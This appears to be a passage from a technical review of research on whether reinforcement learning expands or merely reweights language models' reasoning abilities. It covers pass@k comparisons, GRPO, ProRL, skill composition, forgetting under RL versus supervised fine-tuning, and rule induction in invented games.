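*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT and reinforcement learning more fairly, using the same base model and dataset for both. SFT maintained or increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On Minerva, reinforcement learning solved 41% of problems in one attempt and SFT solved 36%, but within 256 attempts SFT solved 67% and reinforcement learning solved 55%.

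*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) examined the networks' internal activity using *steering vectors*, which are lists of numbers that experimenters add to that activity to push a network towards some behaviour. It derived one vector from a base model's activity. Adding this vector to a reasoning model made the model backtrack, meaning that it abandoned a line of reasoning and tried another. The vector worked about as well as one derived from the reasoning model, but neither vector made the base model backtrack.

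The base model therefore already represented something relevant to backtracking, and later training connected that representation to the behaviour. But this reasoning model was trained by distillation, so the result is evidence about reasoning training in general and only weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a single vector at one layer and left the rest of the model unchanged. For many choices of layer, this recovered a substantial part of the gain from full fine-tuning. Such a vector is much too small to contain a collection of new mathematical methods, so it more plausibly makes the model use methods it already has. Morris and colleagues' success with 13 trainable parameters supports the same interpretation.

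*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) separates the two possibilities more directly. In its hybrid system, the base model generates the text, and a classifier taken from the reasoning model determines when to switch on vectors for particular kinds of reasoning step. The paper's argument is that if the hybrid performs like the reasoning model, then training mainly taught the model when to use each step. But the vectors are trained to reproduce the reasoning model's next tokens, so they may also carry over some of what it learned about how to reason.

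*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) reports broader changes. It describes a model's reasoning as a series of internal states and finds that reasoning models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, move between these states in more differentiated ways than base models do. Transplanting these dynamics into base models improved their performance on hard problems. This is compatible with reuse, since a model can combine old features to organise its work in a new way, but it makes the change harder to describe as a few switches.

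### Lucky guesses and very rare solutions

Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Lucky guesses probably help base models more than models trained with reinforcement learning, because base models' wrong answers are more varied.

Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. For the AIME, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning. The base model had valid solutions to five of the six remaining problems that could be judged, with a seventh too unclear to judge, and the trained model to four of six. Guessing does not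 explain most of the base model's successes, but the AIME samples are very small.

A response that Yue and colleagues print as an example of correct reasoning shows how difficult these checks are. To find how many residents of a town own all four of certain objects, the base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so its answer, 73, is right. One could argue that the problem counts as solved because the method is sound, but the model reached the answer by luck.

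Programming problems are a better test because a program has to pass every check, and it is almost impossible to guess one that does. The base models overtook the trained ones on these problems too.

A more basic difficulty is deciding when a base model "has" a solution. A language model gives every token some probability above zero, so in principle it can produce any text, including a correct proof of any provable theorem. Wu and colleagues therefore count a problem as within a model's reach only if the model solves it within a fixed number of attempts. The number chosen affects which solutions count as present. A solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 56% chance of appearing in 8,192 attempts, so an evaluation of that size would probably count it. If training samples eight responses per question, the same solution would appear in fewer than one in 1,000 of those sets of eight.

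When k is very large, pass@k can thus count a problem as solvable by the base model even if reinforcement learning on that problem would almost never find the solution. If training nevertheless makes such a solution common, it has done something useful that is easy to miss if the change is described only as "reweighting".

### GRPO on unfamiliar strings

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, argue that the limit follows from the mathematics. They start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the weight of every correct response by exp(1/β). If the base model answers correctly with probability Q, the trained model does so with probability

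Q·exp(1/β) / (1 − Q + Q·exp(1/β)).

This is zero when Q is zero, and when Q is tiny the gain is at most a constant times Q.

But the constant can be so large that, with DeepSeekMath's penalty, the formula would raise a success rate of one in a million to more than 99.99%. In practice, training fails on such a problem because the model never samples a correct answer to reinforce.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same weights for all prompts. So training on easy problems can make a correct answer to a hard problem more likely before the model has ever solved the hard one. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens.

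Ni and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on strings such as TSKE3. The operations on these strings included traversal, which replaces each character according to a fixed table, and shift, which moves the first character to the end. They trained each model on prediction, then briefly with SFT on the familiar tasks, and then with GRPO on either familiar or unfamiliar ones.

Models that had seen only one or two traversals in a row scored 0% on three, even after GRPO. When three-step examples made up 2.5% to 33.3% of the original data, GRPO added 8 to 39 points. Models that had seen double traversals and double shifts, but never one of each, scored 0% on the combination, and GRPO did not help. When combined examples made up 2.5% of the data, the models scored 75% before GRPO, which added at most 10 points. Results were similar for longer strings and for a new alphabet.

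One result does not fit the claim that GRPO needs earlier exposure to the task. Models that had seen only tasks with two and three traversals scored 0% on tasks with one, yet GRPO on single traversals raised their score by 6 points. Ni and colleagues explain this result by noting that the longer tasks include single traversals. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means that reinforcement learning can turn part of a known procedure into a separate skill. A measured score of 0% also does not show that the models had no chance of success before GRPO.

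The failures are less informative about large language models, which have seen almost every symbol and many tasks that combine several steps. A network that has never seen a token in training has learned nothing about what the token stands for, so 1,000 GRPO examples are unsurprisingly not enough.

### Longer training

NVIDIA's ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning) is the best-known attempt to go beyond the starting model by training for longer. It uses GRPO with several changes that keep the model's answers varied, and it periodically replaces the reference model in the KL penalty. The ProRL paper argued that narrowing is typical of domains the starting model already knows well, and that reinforcement learning can add much more in other domains.

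NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* repeats the claim that longer training expanded what models could solve, but reports that the gains shrank after thousands of steps and that performance then stalled or declined.

*The Invisible Leash*, some of whose authors had also worked on ProRL, tested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. The clearest evidence in favour of ProRL came from three kinds of puzzle, including one about colouring graphs with 20 points, where the first ProRL model stayed ahead of its starting model at every number of attempts tested. On a harder graph-colouring task, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the ProRL model scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with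 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the starting model scored 40%.

Wu and colleagues then counted the problems that each trained model gained and lost relative to its starting model.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, second version | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
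| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Some of these changes are noise. Even two identical models would differ on problems they solve about once in several thousand attempts, but the gains and losses would be roughly equal. ProRL's 175 losses and 48 gains are far too uneven to be chance, whereas Phi-4's 23 losses and 16 gains could easily be.

The raw counts also make ProRL look worse than it is, because its starting model solved 2,563 problems and failed on only 841, so there were far more solved problems to lose than unsolved ones to gain. ProRL lost 6.8% of the first group and gained 5.7% of the second. Training therefore solved some problems that the starting model had failed in thousands of attempts, but it lost problems that model had solved at nearly the same rate.

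ProRL started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 through supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions. These results therefore show what reinforcement learning adds to a model that already reasons at length, and a model trained only on prediction might behave differently.

### Combining known skills

A model that can do two things separately may learn to do one after the other. If it has never combined them before, the result is arguably a new program made from abilities it already had.

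In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, one solution is 3 × 5 + 7. They recorded each solution as a tree, with smaller calculations as its branches. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on and used tree shapes that had not appeared in training. They learned balanced trees such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable when most of the calculation was in the right-hand branch. This suggests that the models reused smaller calculations as parts of larger ones.

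*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of ordinary mathematics problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. It then tested models on chains of three problems.

| Model size | Training on ordinary problems | Training on joined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The figures are average accuracy over eight attempts, so they show that the models became more reliable on longer chains, but not whether the base models could already sometimes solve them.

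Two other studies found clear limits. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning made models good at two separate mathematical skills, but they usually failed on problems that required both. On problems that called for a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five produced large gains when the SFT data included chains of two, but none when the data included no chains, even though the model could solve each part. *Select and Improve* notes that the lack of gains conflicts with earlier work in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills.

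Much of the disagreement would disappear if reinforcement learning could extend a model's tendency to combine steps but could rarely create one. A model pre-trained on large amounts of text already combines steps occasionally, so reward can strengthen that tendency. The small models in Ni and colleagues' experiments and in *Select and Improve* had no such tendency until the data supplied it.

A model can solve much longer problems when training makes it more reliable at steps it can already do. Suppose a model gets each step of a chain right half the time, and training raises this to 90%. On a chain of five steps, its success rate rises from 3% to 59%, and the base model would almost certainly have solved the problem within 256 attempts. On a chain of 20 steps, the rate rises from about one in a million to 12%. Training has only reweighted what the model does at each step, but the model now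 solves problems that its base model would fail in any realistic number of attempts. Whether reinforcement learning "only reweights" therefore depends on whether we look at single steps or whole solutions.

### Reinforcement learning without SFT first

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, propose that SFT causes the narrowing. They trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and saved copies during training. They then trained each copy with GRPO alone, SFT alone, or SFT followed by GRPO.

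After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, although some runs at this stage failed and the reported figures exclude them. From 10 billion tokens on, GRPO alone matched SFT followed by GRPO, even though GRPO alone uses no worked solutions.

GRPO's effect on pass@32 depended on whether SFT came first. SFT raised pass@32 substantially, and GRPO then lowered it slightly. GRPO applied directly to the base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a model refines the solutions it has already seen to the training questions, but must explore if it hasn't seen any.

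This is good evidence that the training sequence matters, but it does not establish that narrowing occurs only after SFT. Yue and colleagues' mathematics models had no SFT stage and still narrowed. Perhaps Qwen had seen solutions to many of the problems during pre-training, which would have had a similar effect to SFT. But Llama 3.1 8B also narrowed, and tests by Wu, Zhang and colleagues found little sign that it had memorised MATH-500.

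A simpler explanation is that 32 attempts are too few for the base model to catch up. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1% to 10%, pass@32 rises from 28% to 97%, but with 1,024 attempts both the base model and the trained model would solve it almost every time. Yue and colleagues often found the crossover only at higher values of k. Until someone repeats the experiment with hundreds or thousands of attempts, the rise in pass@32 is compatible with both explanations.

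Bansal and colleagues' other results also suggest that what the model has already learned matters. Direct GRPO was less effective on the harder MATH problems. Training on another 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text made GRPO much more effective, whereas a model four times as large started from a higher score but gained no more from GRPO. SFT with about 23 different solutions per problem also gave a higher pass@32 than GRPO, so varied demonstrations can supply solutions that a model's own attempts do not.

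### Frontier models

The largest model of known size in these comparisons has 32 billion parameters. The 2026 studies examined skill composition and internal changes in models up to about that size, but they did not repeat the full pass@k comparison on models that large. The amount of training may matter as much as model size. Yue and colleagues' own run lasted 450 steps on 2,000 problems, compared with 10,400 steps for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

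To test whether reinforcement learning gave a model a new solution, researchers need the model from just before that stage, knowledge of which problems it trained on, and the means to sample thousands of long responses. DeepSeek has published weights that make part of this possible. The companies behind most leading systems release only the final model, shaped by supervised fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning together, and often with tools attached.

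When such a system solves a problem that no earlier model could, outsiders cannot tell which of these stages produced the solution. Even if they could test the earlier model, its failures would be weak evidence that it lacked the solution. If it failed 8,192 times in a row, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 1 in 2,700, at the usual 95% level of confidence.

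## Choosing among equally correct answers: the handwritten-digit experiment

Many questions have more than one right answer, and a reward for correctness does not distinguish between them. Which answer the model learns still matters, because training changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. Models often get worse at old tasks when they learn new ones, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because it tends to settle on the correct answers closest to those the model already gave.

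### Any digit of the right parity

The simplest experiment uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A small network has to name a digit with the same parity as the one in the image. If the image shows a 6, then 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct.

Shenfeld and colleagues first trained the network on 500 of these images and 500 images of clothing, which it had to sort by category. They gave each digit image a random label of the right parity. They then trained copies of the network on digits alone and measured how much accuracy each copy lost on clothing. The clothing task stands in for everything a large model learned before its latest training.

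Some copies learned by SFT from fixed labels. One set of labels used 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. In another, each even digit was randomly labelled 0 or 4, and each odd digit 1 or 5. Other copies learned through GRPO, which rewarded any digit of the right parity. Both methods reached high accuracy on the digits, but SFT lost more accuracy on clothing during training.

Suppose that, for one image of an even digit, the network initially gives 4 a probability of 50%, 8 a probability of 10% and the odd digits a combined 40%. Three perfectly accurate policies lie at different distances from this starting point.

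| Policy | 4 | 8 | Odd digits | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the 5-to-1 ratio | 83% | 17% | 0% | 0.51 nats |
| Always answers 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.69 nats |
| Always answers 8 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.30 nats |

A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. The distance is KL(π, π₀), which averages over the answers of the new policy π, as the KL penalty in reinforcement learning does. When the policy keeps the 5-to-1 ratio, both probabilities grow by a factor of 1/0.6, so the distance is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51. No policy that avoids odd digits can be closer to π₀. A policy that always answers 8 makes that answer ten times as likely as before, so its distance is ln 10, or 2.30.

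If we sample answers from the starting network and discard the odd digits, 4 and 8 keep their original proportions relative to each other, which gives the perfectly accurate policy closest to the starting network. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering does this in general. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, policy-gradient training (the family of methods that includes REINFORCE and GRPO) converges to the closest perfectly accurate policy even without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, every split between 4 and 8 earns full reward, so the path that training takes determines which split it reaches.

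The proof treats each update as a complete fit to the filtered answers, and it requires a set of possible policies with a geometry that neural networks generally lack. If the network instead has one adjustable score each for 4, 8 and "odd", and changes them in small gradient steps, the score for 4 rises faster than the score for 8 because 4 appears in more of the samples. From the same starting point, the ratio of 4s to 8s grows from 5:1 to about 19:1 by the time the odd digits have fallen to 3%.

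The penalty for this drift is small, since even a policy that always answers 4 is only 0.69 nats away. But the drift suggests that reinforcement learning favours the more common answer more strongly than the theorem implies. One solution format also usually took over in the school mathematics experiments, instead of keeping its original share.

### The distance that predicts forgetting

To predict forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues use the opposite direction, KL(π₀, π), which averages over the old network's answers. This divergence is infinite for any policy that gives odd digits zero probability, because the old network gave them 40%. Real networks always leave some probability on wrong answers, so their divergence is finite. If 0.1% remains on the odd digits, the policy that keeps the 5-to-1 ratio has a divergence of 2.09 nats. A policy that leaves another 0.1% on 4 and puts the rest on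 8 has a divergence of 5.27 nats. The two directions give different numbers but rank these policies in the same order.

Across hundreds of runs, a quadratic curve in this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Runs trained with GRPO and runs trained on either set of fixed labels followed the same curve. Measuring the distance in the other direction produced an R² of 0.93, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one direction over the other. Measures of how far the weights had moved had an R² of at most 0.58.

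If distance determines forgetting, SFT should forget least when its labels keep the network as close as possible to its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated such "oracle" labels for each image, which in the example would be 4 and 8 in a ratio of 5 to 1. SFT on these labels preserved more accuracy on clothing than GRPO did. SFT on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched GRPO. Both results suggest that forgetting depends on which answers the network learns to give, rather than on the algorithm used to train it.

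In the language-model experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools. They measured forgetting with tests of common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming, among others. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics answers and GPT-4o the chemistry answers. Because settings such as the learning rate affect both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved.

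When the model learned a new task through GRPO with no KL penalty, its scores on the old tasks hardly changed, but SFT lowered them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. The same difference appeared in simulation when a robot-control model learned to pick up a can, at the risk of forgetting how to open and close drawers. Distance from the old model predicted forgetting less accurately for language models than in the digit experiment, with an R² of 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in their estimates.

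Other work confirms the ordering of the methods but not the law linking forgetting to distance from the starting model. *GFT*, a 2026 paper on a hybrid training method, found that SFT moved a small Qwen mathematics model furthest from its starting point and caused the most forgetting, while GRPO moved it little and caused little forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.52 between distance and forgetting across models, methods and tasks, which would be an R² of 0.27 if the relationship were linear.

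Two of their results show that the law can fail badly across tasks. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on the arithmetic game Countdown, ended 70.6 units from its starting point but lost nothing on other tasks. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with SFT on general-knowledge questions, ended only 3.0 units away but lost 14 points. Response length may explain part of this, because the divergence adds up over the tokens of a response. Within each task, GRPO had both the smallest distance and the least forgetting, so the measure is more useful for comparing methods on one task than for comparing results across tasks.

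### The model's own answers or negative examples

GRPO differs from SFT in two ways that could explain the gap. It trains on answers the current model generates, and it makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two differences by comparing four methods on the chemistry questions.

| | Answers from the current model | Answers from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Learns only from right answers | 1–0 REINFORCE | SFT |
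| Also learns from wrong answers | GRPO | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE gives right answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, so wrong answers have no effect. SimPO trains a model to prefer a right answer to a wrong one. The two methods that used the model's own answers (on-policy data) caused little forgetting, whether or not they also used wrong ones, while SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. This is good evidence that on-policy data matters, although the comparison covers a single task and SimPO also differs from SFT in its loss function.

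Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. Shenfeld and colleagues describe this explanation as learning from negative examples, but in the June 2026 version of their paper, Lai, Zhao and colleagues credit selective updates. GRPO leaves the model unchanged when all the sampled answers to a question get the same score. SFT always pushes the model towards the given answer, even if the model has already mastered the question or is far from able to solve it.

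Lai and colleagues trained a Qwen model on seven sets of questions about images, one after another, with either SFT or GRPO. By the end, accuracy had fallen from its best level on each task by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO. On MMMU, a general test of questions with images, SFT lowered the score from 52.1% to 40.1%, while GRPO raised it to 54.2%. Removing the KL penalty made training unstable but hardly changed the average accuracy across the seven tasks.

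These numbers probably exaggerate the effect of the method itself. SFT used a learning rate ten times as high as GRPO's, so it may have changed the weights more than it needed to. GRPO also learned much less on one task, answering questions about medical images, where it reached 41.3% and SFT 62.2%.

Chen and colleagues tested the explanation with plain REINFORCE, which lacks the group comparison that produces GRPO's selective updates. The table gives the change on the training task and the average change on other tasks, both in percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

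| Training task | SFT: trained / other | REINFORCE: trained / other | GRPO: trained / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |

REINFORCE often learned less than GRPO, but it too preserved most of the model's other abilities. The general-knowledge result is the most informative because REINFORCE gained nearly as much there as SFT and lost nothing elsewhere. Like Lai and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that the KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

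The two explanations overlap, because training on a model's own answers makes updates selective even without any comparison within a group. Plain REINFORCE still updates the model on a question when every sampled answer is right, but those updates roughly cancel. Each answer becomes more likely when the model samples it and less likely when the model samples another, and these effects balance exactly on average if the samples come from the model itself. Training on a fixed answer from another source does not guarantee this balance.

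### Mode-seeking and fresh samples

Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage of on-policy data to the direction of KL divergence each method minimises. SFT minimises the *forward* KL, which pushes a model to cover the whole target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the *reverse* KL, which is *mode-seeking*, meaning the model can settle on one peak, or mode, of the target.

Chen and colleagues simulated a model as a single bell curve that had to move from old knowledge to a new task. The mode-seeking method, reverse KL, caused more forgetting than forward KL, as one might expect, since it can abandon an old peak entirely. By the time the model had learned the task, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.70 with reverse KL and 0.64 with forward KL, on a scale from 0 to 1.

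The result reversed when the model had two bell curves, one on the old knowledge and another nearer the new task. Reverse KL moved the second curve to the new task and left the first almost unchanged. Forward KL took probability from the old curve to cover the new task, and the overlap with the old peak fell by 0.12. A large model has many kinds of behaviour, so it is probably more like the model with two curves than the one with a single curve. But reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from both curves.

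On-policy data also has to come from a fairly recent version of the model. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per question from the initial model, kept the correct ones and used them for SFT. This should cause very little forgetting according to the filtering argument in *RL's Razor*, because these answers come from the closest possible target. Yet the 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on general knowledge. It lost slightly less, 28.9 points, when a much larger model had written the answers.

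A likely reason is that five fixed samples poorly represent a distribution over long texts. The digit network has only ten possible outputs, so a modest number of labels can represent the right proportions, but a written solution can be worded in countless ways. Training repeatedly on the same few samples pulls the model towards their wording. Fresh samples would correct this drift because they reflect the model's current behaviour.

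Chen and colleagues tested SFT on two Qwen models, for instruction following and general knowledge. When they generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT was at least as accurate as SFT on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run came close to GRPO's results. Most of the benefit is therefore available without generating new answers at every training step.

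*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies which tokens in outside answers cause forgetting during SFT. They are tokens to which the model gives a very low probability while giving a different token a high one. The equivalent in the digit task would be a label of 8 on an image that the network gives a 98% probability of being a 4. Such conflicts are much rarer in a model's own answers. When SFT skipped these tokens, forgetting almost disappeared on the paper's benchmarks.

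*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) gives the main evidence against on-policy data as the cause. It studied distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's probabilities, and found that the learning rate affected forgetting far more than the source of the text. At the same learning rate, training on text the student hadn't written usually caused slightly less forgetting than training on its own text. With forward KL, a low learning rate preserved old abilities without reducing performance on the new task.

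Chen and colleagues had less success with a lower learning rate. It reduced forgetting in ordinary SFT, but the model never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes through the data. The teacher's probabilities may explain the difference, because they carry information about many possible next tokens, whereas a written answer gives only one.

### Whether SFT memorises and reinforcement learning generalises

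A stronger claim, now a popular slogan, is that SFT memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. It comes from a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, who found that SFT steadily lowered performance on unfamiliar versions of an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, according to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that many later comparisons measured whether a model kept its old abilities rather than whether it learned something that carries over to new problems.

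*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the slogan in its title by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and measuring its average score on twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised this average from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per question did about as well on mathematics but worse on the other tests, as the slogan predicts.

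However, reinforcement learning had used eight answers per question. When Hou and colleagues gave SFT as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, it did nearly as well on the other tests. Adding about 98,000 wrong answers, so that the totals also matched, made the two methods perform about equally. The wrong answers may have helped because many of their steps were correct.

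SFT on the best mixture of data did better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of that data came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning. The other 10% came from the larger Qwen3-14B. This result shows that SFT can pass on what reinforcement learning achieved, and even improve on it, but it doesn't show that developers could have skipped reinforcement learning.

Some of the differences may also reflect the format of answers more than the reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2%, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.7%, and one trained by SFT on single answers from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%. Random guessing would give about 10%, so 1.1% suggests that the marking program could not find an answer in most responses.

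Hou and colleagues think larger datasets help because they contain more of the rare solution methods. They had another model label the methods in the training answers, and it identified 138. Models trained on more answers per question had seen more of the rare methods and used them more often, and successfully, in other subjects. But these models had also seen more training examples of every other kind, so the link with rare methods is only a correlation.

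*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar view using a theoretical model, in which reinforcement learning strengthens every valid strategy that the base model already has, whereas SFT strengthens only those in the demonstrations. In the paper's experiments, the effects of SFT depended heavily on how well the teacher matched the student. Demonstrations from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the Qwen3 model even scored higher after SFT than the models trained by reinforcement learning.

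*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) also reports that ordinary SFT can match or exceed reinforcement learning when the data are suitable. The slogan fairly describes SFT on a few answers per question from an unfamiliar source, which is how many developers use SFT, but it does not describe a fixed limit of the method.

### The objective and the source of the data

The form of the objective explains little of the difference in forgetting between RL and SFT. 1–0 REINFORCE raises the log probability of correct answers, just as SFT does, but samples those answers from the current model. This change removed most of the forgetting in the chemistry experiment.

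The training objective determines how the network comes to favour one correct answer over another. A parity reward accepts 4 and 8 alike, so the choice between them depends on the network's existing preferences and the details of training. With SFT, the choice depends on the labels, so the network keeps its preferences only if the labels already reflect them, as the oracle labels did.

These findings about SFT do not carry over to pre-training. SFT applies the prediction objective to a narrow set of answers when the model already has many abilities to lose, whereas pre-training starts from random weights and covers a vast range of material. The first phase of the digit experiment, when the network learned digits and clothing together, corresponds to pre-training. In that phase the network acquired the preferences among correct digits that GRPO later tended to keep.

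## Inferring the hidden rules of games

The experiments so far have mostly concerned the programs that training leaves in a model's weights. Training may also change how a trained model explains new evidence in a prompt. Given 3, 6, 12, a model can favour the rule that each number is double the last or the rule that the steps grow by 3 each time. Reinforcement learning might affect which explanation the model prefers, how many it considers and how well it checks them.

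Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested how well models could work out the rules of games from records of play. They concluded that reasoning models do worse at this than models that answer without a long chain of thought. However, the models they compared differ in much more than reinforcement learning.

### Chess, poker, dice and blackjack

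The study covered four non-reasoning models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max and Grok-2) and four reasoning models (o3, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Grok-3-Mini). The non-reasoning models were chat assistants that had been trained further after pretraining, so none of the eight was a base model.

Each game combined ordinary rules with unusual ones. In poker, three of a kind beat two pairs as usual, but the cards 2, 3, 5, 7 and jack, which count as five consecutive primes, beat three of a kind. In the dice game, a roll with a prime total could beat a triple. In blackjack, a hand with a prime total won even if it went over 21.

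The chess games had eight types of piece on a board between 8 and 15 squares wide. Four types followed ordinary rules, such as moving any distance diagonally, and four followed unusual ones. Jin and colleagues had six rules of each kind and used every combination of four from each, which gave 15 × 15 = 225 games. Each type of piece appeared at least three times in a game. The models had to state the rules in words, without expressing any doubt.

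Most models identified over 90% of the ordinary rules. They could do this partly by recognition, since a model that has read about chess needs few examples to identify a knight's move. The unusual rules were much harder. One let a piece move any distance in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically. On this rule, according to the paper's text, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%.

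*Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jin, Zhang and colleagues, is the version of the study published at NeurIPS 2025. Its detailed results show a smaller gap for DeepSeek's models. It also adds OpenAI's o1 and a newer release of R1. The last two columns below are averages over all six rules of each kind.

| Model | Straight line, then two vertically | All unusual chess rules | All ordinary chess rules |
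|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 41% | 99% |
| o1 | 19% | 17% | 99% |
| o3 | 21% | 17% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48% | 31% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 34% | 14% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 38% | 17% | 97% |

Every rule appeared in 150 of the 225 games, so chance alone is unlikely to explain differences as large as those in the third column. On these games, the reasoning models were clearly worse at finding the unusual rules.

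### How little three moves reveal

The record of a chess move gives only its start and end squares, so a model has to guess the path between them. In one published failure, a piece had moved from b1 to i3, which is seven columns across and two rows up. Under the hidden rule, the piece slid seven squares sideways and then moved two squares up. The model instead calculated the straight-line distance, 7.28 squares, and concluded that the piece could reach any square within about 8 squares.

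Both rules allow the move, but the hidden rule allows fewer alternatives. On an empty 15-by-15 board, it allows 28 destinations from b1, while the distance rule allows 65. If players choose among legal moves at random, the move is therefore 65/28, or about 2.3, times as probable under the hidden rule. Three moves with the same ratio would favour the hidden rule by about 12.5 to 1. By Bayes' rule, a model that initially considered the distance rule 20 times as plausible would still prefer it after those three moves.

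With so few examples, a model's starting preferences can decide its answer, as program length can in Solomonoff induction. A wrong answer may therefore come from an unhelpful preference, a failure to think of the right rule, or careless checking, and the accuracy figures do not distinguish between these causes.

GPT-4o marked each answer by comparing it with the intended rule, without seeing the moves, and the majority of three judgements decided the result. A different rule that fitted every move would count as wrong, so the test measures agreement with the intended rule, a stricter standard than consistency with the evidence.

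### Differences between the models

The models in each pair differ in more than reasoning, although Jin and colleagues treat the results as evidence about reasoning. QwQ-32B has 32 billion parameters and is paired with Qwen2.5-Max, Alibaba's largest model at the time. Grok-3-Mini is a small model from a later generation than Grok-2. OpenAI has not published the sizes or training data of GPT-4o and o3.

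The model called DeepSeek-R1 in the main experiment had 32 billion parameters, whereas the full R1 has 671 billion. DeepSeek distilled the smaller model from the full one, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. If it performs badly, the cause could be its size, its original Qwen training or the patterns it learned from R1. The later version of the paper reports the same scores but labels the model as the January release of R1, so it is unclear which model produced them.

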